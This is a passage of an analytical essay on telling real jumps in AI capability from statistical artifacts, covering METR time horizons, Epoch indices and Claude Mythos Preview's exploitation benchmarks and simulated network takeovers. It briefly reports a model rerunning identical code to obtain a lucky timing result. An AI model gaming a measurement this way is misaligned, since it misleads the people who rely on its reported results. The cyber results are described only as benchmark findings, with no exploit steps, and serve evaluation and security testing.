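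In July 2026, Castillo did this systematically in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and had seven models draw each one three times, producing 1,008 pictures. Another AI model rated every picture from one to five for the animal, the vehicle and how well they went together. Special training should have raised a model's scores for pelicans, bicycles or the combination above what its other drawings predicted.

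Castillo found no significant sign of special training. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd of the 48 combinations. He also estimated each laboratory's advantage after adjusting for how hard each subject is to draw. That took 21 statistical tests, three for each model. One test, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles, gave a p-value below 5%, and chance alone would produce about one such result. If the tests were independent, there would be a 66% chance of at least one without any special training. Publishing only the Gemini result could have made it look like evidence of cheating.

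He also noticed that the pelican on a bicycle was the only combination that faced right in all 21 pictures. With 48 combinations to look through, it isn't surprising that one did, even though the result looks like a memorised image. About four fifths of all pelicans and all bicycles in the grid faced right, and two other combinations did so in 20 of 21 pictures.

The grid can't rule out special training. The margins of error average about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, so a smaller boost could go unnoticed, and Castillo didn't check the AI judge's ratings thoroughly. His adjustment also compares each laboratory with the average of the seven, so if all seven had trained on pelicans equally, the boost would only make the prompt look easy. The combination's low ranking is some evidence against that. The grid also can't detect whether a laboratory trained its model on SVG drawing in general,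 as Castillo notes Google does openly. That training would make the model better at drawing, and the pelican would correctly show it, but the improvement wouldn't be evidence of progress in anything else.

### When an example is informative

People inside laboratories also notice the most impressive episodes first. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the first weeks of internal use produced several claims that Claude Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up each claim, it found that the contribution was "real, but smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

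We should expect some shrinkage, for much the same reason that significant results from small tests tend to be exaggerated. An episode attracts attention when the contribution looks large, and it can look large partly because people have misunderstood it. Anthropic acknowledged that following up only the positive claims was selective too. The follow-up would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed, so it can't show whether staff overestimated the model's total contribution. The online summary *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reported that the contributions weren't real, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

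Still, examples can show things that a score can't. An average speed-up would not have revealed that Claude Mythos Preview was rerunning identical code to get a lucky time. In another session in the system card, a user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model confidently gave two contradictory explanations, and only ran the simple test that settled the question when the user asked for it. A benchmark would have recorded one wrong answer, but the transcript also shows the habit behind it, which suggests what to fix.

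Anthropic also explained how it chose these examples. With Claude's help, staff searched internal problem reports for cases that were representative of wider issues and easy to share, and people checked them. These criteria leave room for judgement and may miss failures in confidential work. But readers know the examples come from problem reports, so they won't mistake them for typical sessions.

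Readers can't tell how unusual an example is unless they know the rule used to choose it. If a model does something in one out of every 1,000 outputs, someone who looks through 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of finding a case to show. This applies equally to a brilliant proof, an absurd mistake and the software flaws that a laboratory showcases. A random sample shows ordinary behaviour much better. Ten outputs drawn at random have an 89% chance of including a behaviour that occurs a fifth of the time, and they will usually leave out the one-in-1,000 event.

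A rule for choosing what to show can be simple. Castillo let readers browse the pictures from every model, including the bad ones. The billing company could publish the new model's code for all ten jobs, or pick two of the seven successes and two of the three failures at random and say that it did. It could also show its favourite fix, labelled as the best of ten.

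## How can a real jump be told from a false one?

Suppose the billing company wants its models to do a longer job, moving a customer's records to a new system in 30 steps, where one wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of these jobs. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes about 40%. The engineers would see the success rate rise about tenfold, although the average number of mistakes per job has only fallen from three to about one.

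The table shows what happens if every generation of models makes half as many mistakes as the last.

| Generation | Steps right | 30-step jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.1% |
| Second | 90% | 4% |
| Third | 95% | 21% |
| Fourth | 97.5% | 47% |
| Fifth | 98.75% | 69% |

The second-generation model would score zero on 65% of ten-job tests. Two generations later, the average score would be nearly five out of ten. Real models often notice and fix their mistakes, so their success needn't fall this steeply as jobs get longer. But the same effect occurs to some degree whenever success requires many things to go right.

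The effect is stronger here because the jobs are all equally hard. With five jobs of 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps, the improvement from 90% to 97% would raise the average score from 22% to 42%.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. Other researchers had called an ability "emergent" if small models scored near zero on it and larger ones suddenly did well. In arithmetic tests of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the share of exactly right answers rose sharply with model size, but the improvement was steady when Schaeffer and his colleagues measured how much of each answer was wrong. On a large collection of tasks called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

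However, an exact match may be what the user needs. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, and a model that completes 40% of record transfers may be worth using when one that completes 4% is not. The jump in usefulness is real even if the model's underlying ability improved gradually.

But a step change, as defined earlier, is a departure from the trend, and the step-by-step score is better for detecting that. If the engineers had recorded how many steps each failed attempt completed, they could have seen the score rise through 80%, 90% and 95% and expected the leap. The step-by-step score has a weakness too, since 25 of the 30 steps may be trivial, so it makes sense to report both scores.

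### Testing a new model against the earlier trend

To find out whether a new model departs from the trend, a tester has to estimate the trend without that model's score. Suppose five models, released three months apart, scored 150, 152, 155, 156 and 159 on some index. A straight line fitted to these scores rises by 2.2 points per release and predicts 161 for the next model. All five scores are within 0.6 points of the line, but with so few scores, the 95% prediction interval still runs from 158.6 to 163.4. A score of 165 would be above this interval, but a score of 163 would be consistent with the earlier trend even though it would beat the record by four points.

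Even if progress is perfectly steady, 5% of releases will fall outside such an interval by chance. Over ten releases, the chance of at least one apparent break is about 40%. The tester should therefore run the same test on every past release, using only the data that existed at the time. If most of them also look like breaks, the newest one is not unusual, and the straight line probably describes the trend poorly.

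### Many benchmarks on one scale

Capability indices combine many benchmarks by using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A computer adjusts all of these numbers together until they match the observed results as closely as possible.

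Suppose that *a* is 1 and a model gets 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another. The second benchmark is then 3.6 units harder. If a later model gets 50% on the second, its ability has risen by 1.4 units on the common scale, and the formula predicts 97% on the first. The same improvement in ability therefore produces a gain of 7 points on the first benchmark and 30 points on the second.

The size of a point on an index is arbitrary. Epoch scales its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to make it comparable with its general index. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the general index's record by five points, a quarter of the 20 points between those two scores.

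Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a model "a big leap" requires a scale like a thermometer's, on which one more degree is always the same amount hotter, and that no measure of AI works this way. The objection has merit, because an index treats equal numbers of points as equal changes in log-odds, which is an assumption about ability and not an observation. If the scale is stretched around a certain level, steady progress through that level will look like a jump. A jump that appears on several differently built scales is harder to attribute to such stretching.

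Epoch looked for acceleration on four scales: its general index, the mathematics index, METR's time horizon (which expresses ability as task length) and an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It then added one observation and repeated the process. A flexible curve almost always fits past data better than a straight line, so predicting later data is a much fairer test.

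On three of the four scales, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up. Two separate trend lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. This is about as strong as evidence for a real jump gets, although it concerns a whole class of models and mostly covers programming and mathematics.

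WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that AI labs haven't trained for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

### Anthropic's slope test

In April 2026, Anthropic asked whether Claude Mythos Preview had broken the trend set by the company's earlier models. It used its internal version of Epoch's index and kept only the models that had set a new company record. It then fitted one line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean no change. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

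One unusually good model could produce a spread like that. If an index rises by one point a month and a model is released every three months, a new model that arrives 9 points above the trend scores 12 points higher than the previous one. A line between those two models is four times as steep as the trend, a ratio of 4. Starting the line one model earlier gives 15 points in six months, or a ratio of 2.5, and starting it two models earlier gives a ratio of 2. The ratio falls as the later line includes more ordinary releases. It can't show whether the pace of progress has changed or one model was very good, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

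Besides doubting its choice of benchmarks, Anthropic acknowledged that few data points remained after it discarded the models that set no record. It also acknowledged that Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic drew its error bars by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and called the bars "quite large". They may still be too small, because for a simple average this procedure gives a range about half as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

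Anthropic also repeated the analysis at each past release date, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. That is the right check, but the system card doesn't give the result.

Later models have provided a better test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the same internal index. According to the summary in the blogger Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) instead gives the baseline as the previous twelve months.

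The interval excludes 1, and a year of releases is much better evidence of a lasting change than one model. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Much of that material also had several plausible interpretations.

### How METR's time horizon works

The time horizon has a unit that is easier to picture than index points. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays programmers and other specialists to do the tasks against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts about 230 tasks several times each. METR (2026) describes the curve it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

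*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, *h* is the time horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* was about 12 hours and β was about 0.6. Because β is so low, success falls slowly, and the model's chance of success reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 70 minutes.

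A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 12-hour figure also applies mainly to software work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

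### Why the newest figures are the loosest

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite took people more than 30 hours.

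METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports. (The 14.5 was METR's figure before it corrected a statistical mistake in March.)

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older, so many people took it as a leap. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. If the trend is a doubling every four months, the expected figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 × 2^(2.5/4), or 7.7 hours. That is well inside the interval, so this measurement gives little reason to think that Opus 4.6 broke the trend, though it can't rule out a very large jump.

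METR also tried other reasonable ways of doing the calculation, and most of them lowered the figure:

| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Make both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Most of the drop without public tasks came from a handful of research tasks that required the model to optimise something, a kind of work it was generally good at. Having seen the answers could also produce such a drop, but Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation.

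In another experiment, METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's scores improved, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When the suite has no very long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve, these failures can add hours to the estimate.

In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues replaced the test suite with one whose tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where the work needed judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

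*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can do about a working week's worth of human work on tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 12 hours in February to about 40 hours in September, when Astra came out. This check is rough because the 12-hour figure was very uncertain and the tasks have changed, but it suggests that Astra, which people called a step change on other tests, was roughly on trend on this one.

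One forecast shows how tempting it is to react to a single data point. In January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, then raised this to more than 100 hours after the Opus 4.6 result. A horizon of one working week in November would fall between the two forecasts. The first forecast was clearly too low, and the revision may have overcorrected.

### What the reanalyses found

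Of the many outside checks on METR's chart of horizons against release dates, the most useful for our question is *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which examines what happens if the human times are wrong. This is a serious worry for long tasks. In a comment on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR estimated that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had finished them, while the rest had estimated times.

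ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons of individual models changed much more. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so the doubling time, which is calculated from the slope, stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points to one possible error of this kind, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Whether it did can't be determined from the public data.

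The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that one region of the scale is stretched, as Lewis's argument would lead us to expect. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly from the results, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on the chart. A model that appeared to leap from 4 minutes to 15 may have improved very little.

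Their results mostly affect older models, and they don't dispute the exponential trend. But they warn that tasks longer than those in the old suite could contain another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. Anyone who sees a sudden jump on the new suite will have to rule out such a stretch first.

The trend's future path is harder to predict. The reanalysis in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), but four different growth curves fitted the data about equally well. Horizons would reach one month in September 2028 with steady exponential growth, or in November 2027 with one of the accelerating curves.

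### Claims about a trend and claims about one model

A trend can be estimated fairly well even when every point on it is imprecise. Suppose METR's estimate for each model is typically wrong by a factor of two, too high or too low, independently of the others. With 14 models spread evenly over two years and a true doubling time of four months, the 95% interval for the doubling time would be about 3.1 to 5.6 months. For a single model, the 95% interval would run from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate.

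METR's data are good evidence that time horizons on checkable software tasks have been doubling about every four months. Epoch's comparison of curves is good evidence that progress in programming and mathematics sped up with reasoning models. Slope ratios can also support a claim of acceleration once several models have been released after the breakpoint, but in April Anthropic had only one new model and a choice of three starting points.

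Results for a single model support weak claims better than strong ones. Opus 4.6 completed some tasks that take people more than eight hours. It was probably better than Opus 4.5, and since both models attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task would show this more reliably than comparing their horizons. A horizon of 12 hours was a reasonable central estimate, but 6 or 30 hours would not have been surprising. To show that the model had broken the trend, METR would have needed an interval entirely above 7.7 hours, which required more long tasks.

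## Was the cyber jump reported for Claude Mythos Preview real?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic described the model as "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of one.

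Finding software flaws and exploiting them are different skills, and a model can improve much more at one than at the other. Anthropic's best-known test measured only exploitation. Within two days, the security start-up AISLE published a test that seemed to contradict Anthropic, but it mostly measured whether models could recognise a flaw they were shown. Both tests were small, and it was easy to mistake either one for a measure of overall cyber ability.

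### 250 runs and two flaws

Anthropic's test began with crashes that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had already fixed the flaws that caused them. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and ran each model five times from each category, or 250 runs per model. The models worked on the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox and other defences that protect real users.

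For full marks, a model had to gain enough control to read a secret and copy it to another directory. Partial control earned half marks. This is a good test because a model can't copy the secret just by writing a convincing answer.

Anthropic also noticed that almost every successful run used the same two flaws, whichever category it had started from. It therefore ran a second version of the test without the crashes from those two. The system card shows the results as charts, and *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the test, lists the figures:

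| Model | Full success | Full or partial success | Full success without the two flaws | Full or partial success without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

In the first version, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 181 runs and Opus 4.6 in two. In the second, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in only about 11, assuming there were again 250 runs. Removing two items from a test with 50 independent items can lower a score of 72.4% to 71.3% at worst. Mythos Preview's score fell by 68 points, so the effective sample size was much closer to the number of flaws the models exploited than to 250.

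Across both versions, Mythos Preview exploited only four flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one. If the one was among the four, the models differed on three flaws, all in the new model's favour. If two equally good models differed on three flaws, all three would favour the same model 25% of the time. But the count probably understates what Mythos Preview could do, because it could choose any of the crashes and didn't need to work on a hard flaw after finding an easy one.

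The test was good evidence that Mythos Preview could reliably pick out the most exploitable flaws in this copy of Firefox and exploit them, which Opus 4.6 almost never managed. That is a dangerous skill, but the test didn't show that the model could exploit 72% of browser flaws, or that it was 90 times better at exploitation in general.

There was still a jump despite the 4.4% figure. Without the two easy flaws, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control in 85.2% of runs, compared with 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6% for Opus 4.6. The older models had attempted the same test, so the gap was real, but the headline figure depended heavily on which flaws were in the browser.

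Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the flaws as promising and then wasted its runs failing to exploit them. A model's score therefore depended partly on whether it was distracted by flaws it couldn't exploit.

Anthropic chose the task knowing that Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred earlier attempts. With that many attempts, bad luck can't explain Opus 4.6's low score, but a different task might have shown a smaller gap. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from descriptions. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, with one attempt per task. The difference is about ten standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. However, Epoch AI notes that a later Anthropic system card raised Opus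 4.6's score to 74%, and it suspects the benchmark is essentially saturated.

### Eight small models find the flagship flaw

AISLE runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described tests of three code snippets, two of which contained flaws that Anthropic had showcased. He wanted to know to what extent small, cheap models could reproduce Anthropic's published analysis. Most of these models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

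The main snippet came from FreeBSD, an operating system, and contained a 17-year-old flaw whose discovery Anthropic had presented as a flagship result. Fort isolated the relevant function, explained where its data came from, and asked eight models to assess its security. Each model had one call and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The second snippet contained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only one of the eight models worked out the whole problem, and another, which had done well on FreeBSD, declared the code secure. The third snippet looked dangerous but was harmless. Fort gave it to more than 25 models, and several small ones recognised that it was safe while many large ones did not. No model was best at everything, so he called cyber ability "jagged" and argued that the system around a model matters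 more than the model.

AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because its product is such a system and isn't tied to any one model. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its own claim. Fort published the full transcripts, so readers could check the answers. He also said the tests did not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw by themselves.

The "eight out of eight" result comes from giving just one item to eight models. It supports only the claim that cheap models can recognise this flaw when someone shows them the right function. A model searching for unknown flaws first has to find that function in a codebase that may contain hundreds of thousands of files. There was also no result for Mythos Preview on the same snippets, so the test couldn't compare it with the small models.

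The test had a more basic gap, which a reader named Chase Brower exposed almost immediately. He gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. In other words, the model failed a negative control. Fort called this a fair test and, on 9 April, added results for six models that had each examined both versions three times:

| Model | Flawed version: runs that reported a flaw | Repaired version: runs that reported a flaw |
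|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Overall, the models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. A report therefore raises the odds that the code is flawed by a factor of only 1.5. Suppose ten out of 10,000 functions are flawed. At these rates, the models would flag all ten, along with about 6,660 sound ones. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function closely resembles the flawed one. But even a tenth as many false alarms would mean checking about 670 sound functions to find the ten flawed ones.

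GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on this pair, but it was tested on the repaired code only three times, so its false alarm rate could still be as high as 63%.

Fort took the new results as further evidence that the surrounding system has to filter out mistakes. That's reasonable, but the results also weakened his original comparison. Small models could still often recognise and explain a flaw in an isolated piece of code. There had never been much support for the stronger claim that they could already do what Mythos Preview did, and there was even less after the update.

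### Did GPT-5.5 match it?

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on complete simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a small company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and that it did so in three of ten attempts.

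Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. That rise from 50% to 69% of steps looks like a substantial improvement in an existing ability. When only complete takeovers are counted, the rise from none to 30% looks like a new ability. Both descriptions are accurate, but all-or-nothing scoring makes the change look more sudden, as it did for the 30-step jobs in the previous section.

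OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then also finished the range in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute had found the two models similarly capable. Some people took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated. But equal scores here are weak evidence of equal ability, because the exact 95% interval for three successes in ten runs is 7% to 65%.

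The comparison also used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had received. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No earlier model had finished Cooling Tower. The difference between six successes and GPT-5.5's three is not significant either (Fisher's test, p = 0.37), so evidence of a lead over GPT-5.5 had to come from other tests.

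Even if GPT-5.5 had been equally good, there could still have been a jump, because two companies' models can both be ahead of the earlier trend. The institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons from eight months to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newer models had exceeded even the faster projection.

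### Larger tests of exploitation

In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for Mythos Preview when it released the model. Outside research groups had since released two such benchmarks, although Anthropic staff contributed to one and Anthropic ran its own models on both.

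ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine behind the Chrome browser and keeps the engine's internal sandbox switched on. A program checks each result, with no human or AI grader. Across two versions of the harness combined, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model achieved it on any in the same harness. Because all 21 disagreements favor Mythos Preview, the paired test gives a p-value of about one in a million. The Firefox test had at most three such disagreements. All 41 flaws come from one piece of software, though, so the result is mainly evidence about that engine.

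ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws from browsers, the Linux kernel and other programs. Each attempt had a two-hour limit, and security defences were turned off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15.

ExploitGym also avoids the main problem with the Firefox test. An attempt counts as a success only if another AI model judges that it exploited the assigned flaw and not an easier one nearby. If any flaw counts, the totals rise to 226 and 36, and the ratio between the two models falls from about 10 to about 6. Mythos Preview's relative lead is therefore larger under the rule that stops models from relying on the same easy flaws.

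These benchmarks showed a big gap between two models released two months apart. To find out whether the gap also departed from the trend, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into an index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. In June, it estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. On that trend, a model with its score would have been expected around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

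The interval for Mythos Preview is wide but entirely above zero. This was much better evidence for a step change in exploitation than anything available in April, because it covered many tests and several earlier models. The index also showed the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which didn't appear in many of the first comparisons because their benchmarks were nearly saturated.

The fifteen benchmarks provided less independent evidence than their number suggests. Much of the jump came from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the UK institute's ranges, and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's own test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on all but the institute's ranges, although ExploitBench's developers checked the results for that benchmark.

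The SCONE-Bench figure is also uncertain. Epoch describes the benchmark as having 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview a score of 100%, because Anthropic reported that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. That report seems to refer to an updated version with only 12 contracts. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. If the older models' scores came from the full set, the change of contracts could explain some of the apparent gain on this benchmark. It is unlikely to account for the whole seven months, since the other three sources also showed big gains.

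### Was it better at finding flaws?

Epoch found no public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to be useful, so it used counts of flaws in real software instead. For 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with much more searching. Anthropic's partner programme offered up to $100 million in usage credits. A company that searches three times as much code with the same model will probably find more flaws.

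Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox 150, about twelve times the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148 a month earlier, according to the press report *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150*. Mozilla had also built a new harness in which the AI writes and runs test cases to confirm each suspected flaw, and The Decoder reports that Mozilla used it with other models as well. The model, the harness and the version of Firefox all differed between the two counts, so they can't show how much the model contributed.

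But in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

But curl is only one program, and it is among the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. If few flaws remained, even a much better model would have found very little. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview added little to curl's security at that point, but weaker evidence about the model's ability, because nobody knows how many flaws were left to find.

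Mythos Preview may have improved most at telling real flaws from false ones. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that a few months earlier, open-source projects knew AI-written bug reports mostly for being plausible but wrong. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging how serious a flaw was. A model that can write an exploit can use it to confirm that a flaw is real, so progress in exploitation probably helped. The small models in AISLE's second test did worst at separating real flaws from false ones.

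Anthropic's claim of a step change held up for exploitation but remained unproven for discovery. Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but the counts couldn't show how much better it was than an older model with the same budget.

### One harder network, solved every time

By the end of the year, newer models had overtaken Mythos Preview. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

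GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the institute thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is about 74% or higher. But the institute tested only one network, so the effective sample size for a claim about company networks in general is one. If a single obstacle stops every weaker model and no stronger one, repeated runs will produce this same pattern, with weaker models failing every time and stronger ones succeeding every time.

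The institute also disclosed that it had given the models more access to internal systems than it intended, though no login credentials. The test therefore began roughly where a real attacker would be after gaining a foothold, so the result is not evidence that the models can break in from outside. The mistake matters less for the comparison between models, provided all three had the same advantage, because Sol still failed. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

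Other conditions limit how far the result applies to real attacks. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and the network was smaller than most companies'. But the institute believes the models can do more than this test could show.

Some coverage also led with the best run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest takeover took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was faster and cheaper, but the success rates couldn't reflect this because both were already at the maximum.

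The institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. A model can qualify for that rating in two ways. The first is to develop working exploits for many well-defended real systems, which success on a single simulated network can't show. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. A single example goes further towards showing this, so success on one network is relevant evidence, although the setup error weakens it.

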